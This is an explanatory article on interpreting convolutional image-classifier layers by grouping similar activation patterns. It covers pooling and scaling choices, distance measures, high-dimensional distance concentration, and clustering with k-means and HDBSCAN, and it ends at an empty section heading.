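# Interpreting convolutional layers by grouping similar activation patterns

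## What a convolutional layer computes and why its activations are grouped

A convolutional neural network takes in an image and returns an answer, often a class label such as "zebra". It has a series of layers, each of which computes a new array of numbers from the previous one. Training adjusts the weights in these layers over many labelled images until most of the answers are correct. It isn't clear what the middle layers have learned, because each outputs a large array of numbers with no indication of what they represent.

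One way to interpret such a block is to compute it for many images, group the images or image regions with similar numbers, and look at what each group shows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, did this with small regions of vehicle photographs and found groups that corresponded to wheels and windows. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) groups every region of every training image in a similar way and bases its explanations of single classifications on those groups.

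### The numbers a layer puts out

Take the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Its output is an array of 14 by 14 by 512 numbers. The 512 comes from the filters. A filter is a small set of weights, here a 3 by 3 window that reaches through the whole depth of the incoming array. The layer lays this window over one place in that array, multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum by zero if it is negative. That gives one activation. The layer then moves the same window, weights unchanged, to the next place, until it has filled a grid of 14 by 14 activations. This grid is a feature map, and one cell of it is a position. A filter together with its output is a channel. (Papers also write unit, neuron or filter.)

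With 512 channels and 14 × 14 = 196 positions, the layer produces 196 × 512 = 100,352 activations per image. The 196 activations in a channel show where in the image its filter found a match. At each position, the activations from all 512 channels form a vector that describes one part of the image. If the image is 224 pixels wide, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, but each vector depends on a patch much wider than that, so the patches overlap heavily.

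An activation pattern is the activations of all the channels taken together. It can cover a single position (512 numbers) or a whole image (100,352 numbers, or 512 after averaging each feature map).

Similar activation patterns matter because later layers receive no other information about the image. If two images produced exactly the same 100,352 activations, VGG-16 would have to give them the same label. In practice, different images produce patterns that are at most similar, and they may still get different labels because a later layer can magnify a small difference or remove a large one. Similarity is still a reasonable starting point for grouping. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) even describes a network as a clustering algorithm. Its early layers often group images from different classes that share some feature, while deeper layers tend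 to group images of the same class. A group from a deep layer may therefore provide little information beyond the label.

### Reading a channel from its strongest images

The older practice looks at one channel at a time and asks which images activate it most. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) writes it as

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, taken over the available images x,

where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x and eᵢ picks out channel i. For one channel in a network that reads digits, the search returned a row of 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. A person looks at the row and names the channel. The top nine images are a common choice, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), and *DUNE* (2026), a method for channels with several meanings, still begins by collecting a channel's strongest activations.

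This reading is sometimes right. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes channels whose strongest images reliably show curves at one orientation, and whose moderately strong images show less perfect curves or curves slightly off that orientation. It gives six further arguments that these channels detect curves, including tests with synthetic curves and rotated images, and a reading of the weights.

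The images that activate a channel most strongly account for little of its overall behaviour. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the activations of each channel in ResNet-50, another image classifier, to zero, one channel at a time. They then measured how much each of 50,000 test images contributed to the change in accuracy and in loss, the error score that training minimises. On average, the 15 most activating images accounted for 0.258% of a channel's total effect, the top 100 for 1.52% and the top tenth for about 31%. Fifteen images are only 0.03% of the set, so they account for eight or nine times their share. The total also includes every absolute change, however small, which makes the contribution of any few images look small. But images with lower activations can also show different things from the top images. One channel in the last block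 of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, which the top 15 images alone would not show.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels channels automatically, showed the same drift. Its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include things only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours held up better than labels for objects. The drift occurs partly because a set of probe images (the images fed through the network to collect activations) contains a limited number of pictures of any one object, and once those run out, the next images must show something else.

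The opposite error also occurs, when a detector's top images are all of one kind but many other images of that kind activate it weakly or not at all. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines an apparent Monarch butterfly detector in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The detector is in a layer after the convolutional ones, where each unit outputs a single number. Monarch images are spread across its whole range of activations, and 72 of them (5.8%) produce an activation of exactly zero.

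Looking at more images per channel would fix some of this, but not where a feature is spread over several channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that this must happen, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene and so must represent some concepts by combinations of channels. They tested this on photographs labelled with over a thousand concepts. For each concept, they learned a weighted combination of all the channels in an AlexNet layer and compared it with the best single channel. In the fifth convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts at outlining the concept in the image, and for 88.1% at detecting whether it was present. A combination has more weights to tune, but they scored it on images that were not used to learn those weights. They attributed most of the cases where the combination did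 worse to concepts with very few examples or very small objects. Outlining worked best with about 16 channels for objects and 128 for colours.

Labelling channels one by one misses what combinations of channels represent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) labels channels this way and lists this among its limitations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares channels to the letters of the alphabet, which make up English but reveal less than words do about what it can express.

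A single channel can also respond to unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a channel in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images optimised to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing in between, which suggests that the channel isn't detecting a subtle feature that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues suspect that polysemantic channels arise because the network spreads each feature over many channels in order to fit in more features than it has channels. A channel that responds to several kinds of object can still detect a single feature. Fong and Vedaldi show one that responds to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects the torso of a grazing animal.

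In principle, comparing whole activation patterns avoids both difficulties. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) illustrates this with a drawing of six images, each with its activations plotted across the channels of a layer. A search for maxima finds the images with the highest peaks. A search for similar profiles finds images whose activations rise and fall together, even if none of them has the highest activation on any channel. Suppose images A, B and C produce the activations (9, 1, 0), (0, 9, 1) and (1, 0, 9) on three channels, while D and E produce (5, 5, 1) and (5, 4, 1). A search for the strongest image on each channel returns A, B and C but misses D and E, the only two images with nearly the same activations.

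### Four claims about one group

Suppose an algorithm returns a group of activation patterns whose pictures show striped animals on grass, mostly zebras with a few tigers. Saying that the layer has learned to recognise striped animals would conflate four claims.

1. These images have similar activations.
2. They share a visible property.
3. That property is why their activations are similar.
4. The network's output depends on that property.

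The algorithm groups activations that are similar, given how they were prepared and how similarity was measured. The corresponding pictures may still have nothing in common that a person could point to. A viewer might look at only a dozen of a group's three hundred pictures, and the rest may include a harbour and a plate of pasta. In the vehicle photographs, Wang and colleagues judged roughly 70% of their groups to be visually tight, compared with about 30% for single channels. That still left many loose groups, and a few groups corresponded to no obvious part of a vehicle.

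Even if every picture in a group shows a striped animal, their activations may be similar because of the grass. Zebra photos usually show grassland too, so looking at the group can't establish whether the stripes or the grass are responsible. If grass is the cause, a plain brown antelope on the same grassland would join the group and a zebra in a concrete enclosure would not. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* raises the same problem for a single channel that responds to a bird on a branch, since the channel could be responding to either the bird or the branch.

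When Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to name some groups, the names mostly matched, but the researchers warn that a name everyone accepts may not reflect what the model responds to. Testing a name requires changing the image. *LINE* (2026) does this for single channels by using a generative model to erase the object that the label names while keeping the rest of the scene. For two ResNet-50 channels, labelled "volcano" and "steam train", the activation fell to near zero. These are illustrative cases, and the erasing has its own limits. For the zebras, the equivalent test would be to repaint the coats plain brown, keep the grass, and see whether the images leave the group.

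If the brown zebras do leave the group, stripes explain the group, but claim 4 is still open. The network may still label these animals zebras, either because later layers give this pattern little weight or because the animal's outline is enough for the label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the same question about a single channel that seems to detect cat heads, namely whether the classifier gets worse at recognizing cats without it.

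"Activation Atlas" tests whether an activation pattern affects the network's output. In its map of averaged patterns, one seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink inner mouth. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to great white shark. Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 images, switched the label to the intended class in about 2 cases out of 5. The test also used patches of random noise, to check that covering part of the picture was not the whole cause. The patches were chosen by hand for one network, and the paper reports that not every comparison of two classes reveals such a patch.

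Claim 4 can also be true when claim 3 is false. The network might use other channels to detect stripes, while this group formed because of grass. Finding that the label depends on stripes would then not support interpreting the group as representing stripes.

### What people use the groups for

Some uses don't require all of these claims to be true. Inspecting a set of images, for example, requires only the first two. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* suggests passing an unfamiliar collection through a trained network and using the resulting map to summarize what the collection contains. If an expected group doesn't appear, the collection may be missing data.

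A shortcut is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training images, so a network can rely on it and fail on images where the two don't occur together. In a late block of ResNet-50 V2, Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of activations from images of people holding fish. They then checked the training images for the tench, a freshwater fish, and saw that almost all of them show a person holding one. Anyone can verify this pattern in the images, but Bäuerle and colleagues only suspect that the network recognises a tench by the person holding it. They did not test this by erasing the people and checking whether the network still predicted the label.

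Researchers also use groups to compare models. The same paper follows images that three networks label as indigo bunting, a blue songbird. In Inception V3, the groups progress from plain backgrounds to blue birds to indigo buntings. The blue-bird group was missing in ResNet-50 V2. The older ResNet-50 lacked both the blue-bird and plain-background groups, and its final group also contained other bird species. A group can be absent because the algorithm failed to form it, and the paper notes that different subsets of the images can produce different groups, so the missing groups don't establish that the weaker network lacks the intermediate concepts.

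## Preparing activations so that images can be compared

Grouping activation patterns first requires choosing a layer, a set of probe images, a way to pool each feature map, a way to scale the channels and a distance measure. Each choice can create or remove a group without any change to the network. Bäuerle and colleagues set out a full procedure for making these choices. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) later replaced that procedure's pooling, scaling and distance measure, and tested both versions on ResNet-50 and on a network that decodes radio signals.

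### Which layer

Bäuerle and colleagues found fewer groups in early layers, and those groups were harder to interpret. They suspect this is because a late layer can describe a type of image with a few high-level features, such as grass, fur and a dog's snout. An early layer responds to colours and line segments, and two photographs of dogs rarely contain the same mix of those. If that is right, simpler images should produce interpretable groups even in an early layer, and they suggest adding images with uniform colours and simple patterns. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, they found that the first convolutional layer already separated left-leaning, upright and right-leaning 1s, which fits this explanation.

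Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) trained two sets of classifiers on the activations at each layer of a three-layer digit-reading network. One set detected four visual concepts in an image, and the other detected which group the image belonged to. Both sets were more accurate at layers closer to the output. The group classifiers were more accurate than the concept classifiers, which is unsurprising because images are grouped by how close their activations are, while images that share a concept may not have similar activations. These are pilot results on very simple images.

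In deeper layers, the groups match the class labels more closely. When Bäuerle and colleagues followed one photograph of a moving van through ResNet-50, it belonged first to a group of objects in nature, then to a group of vehicles, and in the last layer to a group of moving vans. Someone looking for properties that cut across classes will usually do better a block or two before the last layer.

### Which images

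The probe images can come from the training set, the test set or elsewhere, and they need no labels. But if no probe image contains a concept, no group can show it, even if the network has learned it. Bäuerle and colleagues saw a mild case of this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training and test images both produced a group of red trucks, but only the training images produced a group of night scenes.

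Using more images also produced more groups, and finer ones, in most layers. For the larger networks, the researchers used 1% of the training photographs in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. That is about 12 or 13 photographs per class, and a group needed at least five members. A property that appears in a third of one class's photographs, and nowhere else, would therefore appear about four times, too few to form a group. To study differences within a class, it would be better to use many images of that class alone, which the paper also mentions as an option.

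*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the content of the images changes an interpretation. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes and labelled 123 of its channels twice, once with images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from Pascal. Sixty channels received very different labels. Channel 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. When the researchers checked how well channels matched their labels from the other collection, the scores were usually below the threshold for a match, which suggests that polysemantic channels don't explain most of these differences.

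They ran a similar test on directions, learning one from each collection for each of 32 concepts. Each direction detected its concept reasonably well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They suspect the collections' different mixes of images caused this, since dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

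These methods start from a fixed list of labels, which may cause part of the disagreement. Grouping needs no list, but a person still names each group from the pictures that happen to be in it, so I see no reason to expect grouping to avoid the problem.

 Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using probe images that resemble the network's training data.

Results from Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, support that advice. They averaged the activations of 100 images of a kind and measured how far single images of that kind lay from the average. Photographs of cats, dogs and cars, which ResNet-50 had learned to classify, lay fairly close. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian floor art, lay much further away, and neither is among the network's classes. For rangoli, the network's unfamiliarity with the designs is one possible reason, and another is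 that they differ from one another more than cats do.

The same study found that the source of the photographs can matter even when the subject is the same. Street scenes from Turkey were further from the average Indian street scene than other Indian street scenes were. Standing cats, however, were about as close to the average sleeping cat as sleeping cats were. If the probe images come from two countries or two cameras, some groups may therefore reflect where the pictures came from.

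### How to pool each feature map

A zebra on the left of a photograph and a zebra on the right activate the same channels at different positions. If an algorithm compares the two images position by position, it sets zebra against grass twice and finds them dissimilar. Pooling avoids this by replacing each feature map with one or two numbers that do not depend on location. Bäuerle and colleagues compare four versions:

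- the maximum, which gives the strongest match anywhere in the image;
- the minimum and maximum, which give the range;
- the mean, which gives the amount of the feature in the whole image;
- the mean and standard deviation, which give the amount and how unevenly it is spread.

Three feature maps, each with four positions, show the difference. A feature is strong at one position in the "spot" map, weak at every position in the "faint" map, and strong at every position in the "full" map.

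| Feature map | Maximum | Minimum and maximum | Mean | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot [8, 0, 0, 0] | 8 | 0 and 8 | 2 | 2 and 3.46 |
| Faint [2, 2, 2, 2] | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Full [8, 8, 8, 8] | 8 | 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 and 0 |

The spot and full maps have the same maximum, and the spot and faint maps have the same mean. The mean and standard deviation together separate all three. The range, meaning the minimum and maximum together, also separates them, but only because these maps are so small and tidy. Many layers replace negative values with zero, so a real feature map with 196 positions nearly always contains a zero, and its minimum doesn't help tell it apart from other maps. For example, changing one cell of the full map to get [8, 8, 8, 0] gives it the same range as the spot map, although its mean is 6 and the spot map's is 2.

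Bäuerle and colleagues found this pattern in a comparison in an early block of Inception V3. Some ImageNet photographs show an object cut out on an artificial white background, and others just contain something white or bright. With the maximum or the range, one group mixed the two kinds. The mean gave three groups of white-background images that differed only slightly. The mean with the standard deviation put most of the white-background images into a single group and separated them best from the others. Judging by the table, this is probably because a white shirt can match the peak activation of a white background but covers far less of the image.

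The researchers conclude that the mean is best for finding many groups, and the mean with the standard deviation is best for telling groups apart. Finding more groups isn't necessarily better, since three groups here represented the same property. The second conclusion rests mainly on this one property in one layer. Without pooling, they found fewer groups, most of which also appeared with the other methods. The most stable groups tended to appear whichever pooling they used, which is a reason to run at least two versions and trust the groups they share.

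Averaging each feature map remains common. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does this on one late layer of a ResNet-18, and ResNet-50 itself averages each of its last feature maps before classifying an image.

All four versions also discard information about which features occur at the same position. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to fur. A striped animal activates both channels at the same positions, while a plain animal beside a striped awning activates them at different positions, but the pooled values for the two images can be identical. Methods for grouping parts of images keep this information because they compare positions separately.

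### How to scale the channels

Channels differ in range. One may produce activations between 0 and 1, another between 0 and 10. If two images differ by half the range in each, the squared differences are 0.25 and 25, so the second channel counts a hundred times as much. That would be fine if a wide range meant that the channel mattered more, but the next layer can multiply a small activation by a large weight. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore treat the relative importance of the channels as unknown and give them all the same range. They divide each channel by its largest absolute activation over the probe images:

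scaled activation of channel u for image i = aᵢ,ᵤ / maxⱼ |aⱼ,ᵤ|,

where j runs over all probe images. Channels without negative activations end up between 0 and 1, and the others between −1 and 1.

The formula does not subtract anything, so zero stays zero. The researchers want to keep zero fixed because it means that a feature is absent, while a negative activation can represent an opposite feature, such as a curved line where a positive one represents a straight line. This makes the scaled numbers easier to interpret but does not affect the groups. Their distance measure depends only on differences between images, and subtracting the same constant from a channel in every image would not change those differences. A fixed zero does matter for cosine similarity, which measures angles from the zero point.

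The order of pooling and scaling also matters. Suppose a channel's strongest response is an activation of 10 at one of 196 positions and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is about 0.05. Dividing by 10 before averaging gives 0.005, while a channel that fills its whole map can reach 1, so small features would hardly count. If each mean is calculated first and then divided by that channel's largest mean, both channels can reach 1. Tuononen and colleagues describe the recipe with pooling first.

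The weakness of the formula is that a single image can set a channel's scale. If a channel's mean activation lies between 0 and 2 for 9,999 images but is 40 for one odd image, scaling puts the 9,999 images between 0 and 0.05, and the channel has almost no influence on the distances between them. Removing the odd image restores its influence. Conversely, the formula stretches a channel that barely responds to any probe image to the full range, along with any noise it contains. Dividing by a high percentile instead of the maximum would keep zero in place and fix the first problem, but it wouldn't fix the second.

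### Keeping more than the mean

Tuononen and colleagues instead standardise each channel by subtracting its mean over all probe images and dividing by its standard deviation. This is less sensitive to a single odd image. If the 9,999 ordinary values above have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the value of 40 raises the standard deviation only to about 0.63 but raises the maximum from 2 to 40.

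They then replace pooling to one or two numbers with an estimate of how a channel's activations are distributed within an image. The method places a small bell curve on each activation in the feature map and adds the curves up:

f(a) = (1 / QH) Σ K((a − a_q) / H).

Here Q is the number of positions, a_q is the standardised activation at position q, K is the bell curve and H = Q^(−1/5) is its width, about 0.35 for a map of 14 by 14. f(a) is high where many positions have an activation near a. For the spot map, f would have a tall peak at the value for "absent" and a low peak at the value for "strong". Like ordinary pooling, f discards the location of the activations, but it keeps the shape of their distribution.

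The researchers sample the curve at ten evenly spaced points from −2.576 to 2.576, a range that covers 99% of a normal distribution, to get a list of fixed length. A layer with 1,024 channels then gives 10,240 numbers per image. The limits reduce the influence of outliers, but they also cut off strong activations. A position 5 standard deviations above the mean and one 10 above it both lie beyond the last point, so the ten numbers are the same in either case. That difference may be what matters for a channel that is inactive almost everywhere and responds sharply to one small thing.

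Two images now correspond to two long lists of curve heights, g and h. Tuononen and colleagues compare them with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far each list is from the average of the two:

D = √( ½ Σ [ g log(2g / (g + h)) + h log(2h / (g + h)) ] ),

with the sum taken over all entries. It is zero for identical lists and the same in both directions. Compared with ordinary distance, it gives more weight to places where one curve is zero and the other is not. Heights of 0.4 and 0 add 0.277 to the sum, and heights of 0.4 and 0.2 add 0.034, about an eighth as much. With squared differences the second pair would add a quarter as much as the first.

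The benefit is uncertain. With the original grouping settings, the new preparation did not reduce the large share of ResNet-50 images left outside every group. The result was better for the radio network, where the researchers formed groups from familiar signals and then presented signals whose echoes were spread over a much longer time. The original preparation assigned 15.6% of these to an existing group, and the new one assigned only two signals. But the new one also left out more of the familiar test signals, 21% compared with about 8%. The researchers tested one kind of unfamiliar signal, and because they changed the scaling, the pooling and the distance together, the result doesn't show which change helped.

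### Which distance

Bäuerle and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each channel. Three common alternatives treat the channels differently.

Cosine distance compares only the proportions between channels. The patterns (5, 5, 1) and (10, 10, 2) are about 7.1 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is zero. Ignoring overall magnitude is useful when the same object fills twice as much of one image as of another, since this can double the mean activations. But it is harmful if the amount of a feature is what distinguishes the images.

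Mahalanobis distance corrects for channels that rise and fall together, so ten channels responding to the same grass do not count ten times. It requires an estimate of how each pair of channels varies together, and 2,048 channels form about 2.1 million pairs, so a reliable estimate requires many images.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. Ponde and colleagues divide an image's activations by their sum, so that each channel has a share P of the total. They do the same for the average pattern of a class to get shares Q, then calculate Σ P log(P / Q). Like cosine distance, this ignores the overall strength of the activations. It requires that none of them be negative.

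They tried all four distance measures on cats, dogs and cars, using the last layer before the classifier in ResNet-50 and in MobileNetV2, a smaller network. Every measure placed cats nearer to dogs than to cars, so broad differences between familiar classes show up whichever measure is used. The test provides little evidence about finer groups, such as striped animals against spotted ones, where the choice of measure is more likely to matter.

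### Why distances become alike when there are many numbers

Tuononen and colleagues also tried grouping the radio network's activations without pooling or scaling. The network's last block outputs 21,504 numbers per sample (14 by 192 by 8). None of the 40,000 samples were assigned to a group at any group size they tried for that block. One run on an earlier block gave the same result, and a run on a third block had not finished after 341 hours. The researchers think the likely cause is the "curse of dimensionality", several problems that arise when each item is described by very many numbers.

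The problem here is that distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but its random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the variation becomes small compared with the total. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a standard normal distribution. In 300 dimensions, most distances are near 25 and none is below 20, whereas in 3 dimensions some points are very close together.

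Each dimension adds 2 to the squared distance on average, so the typical distance in n dimensions is about √(2n). For large n, the standard deviation of the distance stays near 1. The typical distance is about 24.5 for n = 300, and it would be about 448 for the 100,352 activations of the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Every image would still have a nearest neighbour, but a little noise could change which image that is.

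Irrelevant channels can hide a real difference in the same way. Suppose two kinds of image differ by 5 standard deviations in one channel, which would be enough to separate them easily, and 299 other channels contain only noise. Across all 300 channels, two images of the same kind are typically √600 ≈ 24.5 apart, and two of different kinds are √625 = 25 apart.

Switching to another distance measure may not help. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same loss of contrast in standardised normal, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and also with cosine similarity. In addition, points slightly nearer the centre of the data become the nearest neighbours of many others without being close to any of them. *Prediction hubs* calls such points "nuisance hubs".

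Real activations are correlated, because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image and many channels respond together. If 100,352 activations varied in only 50 independent ways, distances between images would behave roughly as they do in 50 dimensions, with a spread of about 10% of the typical distance. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) uses highly redundant data and reports that concentration affects the distances but does not destroy the signal. The cats, dogs and cars also remained separate in ResNet-50, with 2,048 numbers per image.

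So the number of values can't fully explain the failure in the radio network. Its activations were also unscaled, and without pooling, the same feature at two positions counts as two different features, though Bäuerle and colleagues still found some groups of photographs using unpooled activations. A quick check before grouping is to plot the distances between a few thousand random pairs of probe images. If nearly all the distances fall in one narrow peak, with no pairs much closer than the rest, the algorithm has little basis for forming groups, and stronger pooling or fewer channels is worth trying first.

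## Finding groups of images, and the images that fit none

After pooling and scaling, each probe image is represented by a list of numbers, one or more for every channel. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists together. Some algorithms require the number of groups to be set in advance. Some put every image in a group, even if it resembles nothing else there, while others can leave images ungrouped. Using the settings that Bäuerle and colleagues recommend, Tuononen and colleagues found that 73 to 95% of photographs belonged to no group.

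### k-means puts every image in a group

k-means starts from a chosen number of groups, k. It places k centres among the images, often at random, and then repeats two steps. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, and it moves each centre to the average of the images assigned to it. It stops when the assignments no longer change. No round can increase the total

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the activation pattern of image i and cᵢ is the centre of its group.

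Suppose a single number describes each of seven images: 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.45, 0.47, 0.51 and 0.95. The first six form two tight trios, and 0.95 is far from both. With k = 2, the best solution groups 0.95 with 0.45, 0.47 and 0.51, for a total squared distance to the group centres of 0.171. Leaving 0.95 by itself and merging the two trios would give 0.190. The centre of the group of four is 0.595, which is not close to any of its members. k-means can also miss the best solution. If the centres start at 0.12 and 0.95, it merges the trios and stops.

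With k = 3, the best solution puts each trio in its own group and 0.95 in a group by itself. Choosing the right k therefore solves the problem here, but nobody knows the right k for thousands of photographs and 2,048 channels.

One approach is to try several algorithms or values of k and score the results. Lambert, Soni and colleagues do this in *Clustering for Explainability* (2024), although they group the feature maps of one image rather than whole images. They took the 2,048 feature maps in the last layer of a ResNet-50 variant, reduced each to a few numbers, and divided them into five groups. Their main score was the silhouette, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares an item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The average score was 0.64 for k-means, 0.61 and 0.62 for two hierarchical methods, and −0.03 for a Gaussian mixture model.

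The higher silhouette score for k-means is weak evidence that it finds more meaningful groups, because the silhouette measures how compact and well separated groups are, and k-means is designed to produce compact ones. The score also fell as the number of groups rose from 3 to 9, so using it to choose k would have favoured very few groups, whatever the layer had learned.

Bäuerle and colleagues rejected k-means because the number of concepts in a layer is unknown. They chose HDBSCAN because it needs few settings, runs fast enough on long lists of numbers, and handles images that fit no group.

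### How HDBSCAN builds its tree

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) looks for regions where many images lie close together, separated by regions with few. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python library, divides the algorithm into five steps: adjust the distances for density, connect the images in a tree, turn the tree into a hierarchy, simplify the hierarchy, and select groups from it. The seven values above are enough to illustrate all five steps.

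The adjustment begins with the core distance, which is an image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. (This k has nothing to do with the number of groups in k-means.) A small core distance means that the image lies in a crowded region. Taking the second nearest other value in the example gives:

| Value | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

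HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) between two images with their mutual reachability distance:

m(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}.

The values 0.45 and 0.47 are 0.02 apart, but their mutual reachability distance is 0.06 because 0.45 has a core distance of 0.06. For 0.51 and 0.95, the distance rises from 0.44 to 0.48. An image in a sparse region is thus at least its own core distance away from every other image. This makes it harder for a few stray images between two groups to link the groups.

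Next, HDBSCAN connects all the images in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that leaves no image disconnected. The seven values need six links: two of length 0.05 within the lower trio, two of 0.06 within the upper trio, one of 0.30 between the trios, and one of 0.48 to the remaining value, 0.95.

Removing the links from longest to shortest gives the hierarchy. Removing the 0.48 link separates 0.95 from the other six, and removing the 0.30 link splits those six into the two trios. The upper trio splits at 0.06 and the lower one at 0.05.

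A hierarchy of ten thousand images contains thousands of such separations, and in most of them only one or two images split off. The simplifying step ignores these by setting a minimum group size, and the result is called the condensed tree. With a minimum of three, 0.95 is too small a piece to be a group, so it drops out at 0.48 and the remaining six stay the same group. At 0.30 both pieces have three members, so the group splits into two new ones. If the minimum were four, neither trio would be large enough, and the tree would contain no group smaller than the whole set.

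DBSCAN, an older algorithm, uses one fixed distance for all groups. hdbscan's *Getting More Information About a Clustering* explains that cutting HDBSCAN's tree at a given distance produces the DBSCAN result for that distance. In the example, a cut at 0.20 gives the two trios, a cut at 0.40 merges them, and a cut at 0.055 keeps only the lower trio. Bäuerle and colleagues decided against DBSCAN because the right distance varies between networks and between sets of images. It can also vary within one layer. Photographs of one bird species against plain sky may lie much closer together than photographs of kitchens, and HDBSCAN can select the birds at one level of the tree and the kitchens at another.

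### Leaf selection and excess of mass

The condensed tree contains large groups that split into smaller ones, and an image can belong to only one group in the final result. HDBSCAN therefore needs a rule for choosing between a group and its parts.

Leaf selection always takes the groups at the ends of the branches, those that never split again. Excess of mass, the default according to hdbscan's *API Reference*, prefers groups that survive over a wide range of distances. It gives each group a score,

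S = Σ (1/d_leave − 1/d_form),

summed over the group's members. Here d_form is the distance at which the group first separates from the rest, and d_leave is the distance at which a member leaves it, either by dropping out or because the group splits. The inverse of a distance serves as a measure of density. Papers call this score stability, and they call a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1 persistence.

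The lower trio forms at 0.30 and splits up at 0.05, so its score is 3 × (20 − 3.33) = 50. The upper trio scores 3 × (16.67 − 3.33) = 40. The whole set, for which 1/d_form is zero, scores about 22. Excess of mass compares each group's score with the combined score of the groups inside it and keeps whichever scores higher. The two trios have a combined score of 90, which is more than 22, so it selects them. Leaf selection also selects the two trios.

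Excess of mass and leaf selection disagree when the split is shallow. Suppose the values are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.23, 0.25, 0.29, 0.40, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.84. The three highest separate from the rest at a distance of 0.39. Of the remaining seven, 0.40 drops out at a distance of 0.15, and the other six split into two trios at 0.08. The group of seven scores about 64, while the two trios inside it score 22.5 and 12.5. Excess of mass therefore keeps the seven together, so every value belongs to a group. Leaf selection returns three trios and leaves out 0.40, which dropped out of the larger group before it split into trios.

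The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real layer. An image can lie clearly within a broad group, such as vehicles, but outside all the small dense patches in that group. Excess of mass may include it in the vehicle group, but leaf selection leaves it out as soon as the group splits into those patches.

### The settings for Neural Activation Patterns

Bäuerle and colleagues use leaf selection because they wanted smaller groups with more uniform members. They found that excess of mass captured coarse concepts that were hard to understand from the images. They set both the minimum group size and the number of neighbours used to calculate the core distance to five, and found that this worked for all their networks. A user who wants fewer, larger groups can raise these values.

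Processing each layer of the large networks took about an hour with 1% of ImageNet's training photographs, while the two small networks took minutes with their complete test sets. The viewing tool shows the most persistent groups first and, within each group, the most persistent images first.

Averaged feature maps produced the most groups and unpooled maps produced few, but the number of groups also depends on the network. ResNet-50 V2 produced more groups than ResNet-50, although the two have the same number of weights. V2 is also more accurate. The researchers suggest that V2 may have learned more, or that the difference in architecture may be responsible.

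In the small CIFAR-10 network, the number of groups rose with the number of images in much the same way for training and test images. It did not rise in the same way in a layer that only rearranges the feature maps into one long list. The procedure does not pool this list, so the location of each feature still matters.

The number of groups grows with the number of images, so it is hard to treat it as the number of things a layer has learned. Because the minimum group size stays at five, a rare property may form a group in a large sample but not in a small one, even with the same network. Comparing two layers or networks therefore requires the same images and settings, and even then a difference in the number of groups may come from how well the settings suit each one.

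Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how many images stayed outside every group. They describe an ideal group as one that contains every probe image showing a concept and no others, with no second group showing the same concept, but say that real images and algorithms cannot achieve this. Someone looking at the pictures in a group can spot members that don't belong, but can't tell how many images with the same property are missing.

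### How many images the settings leave out

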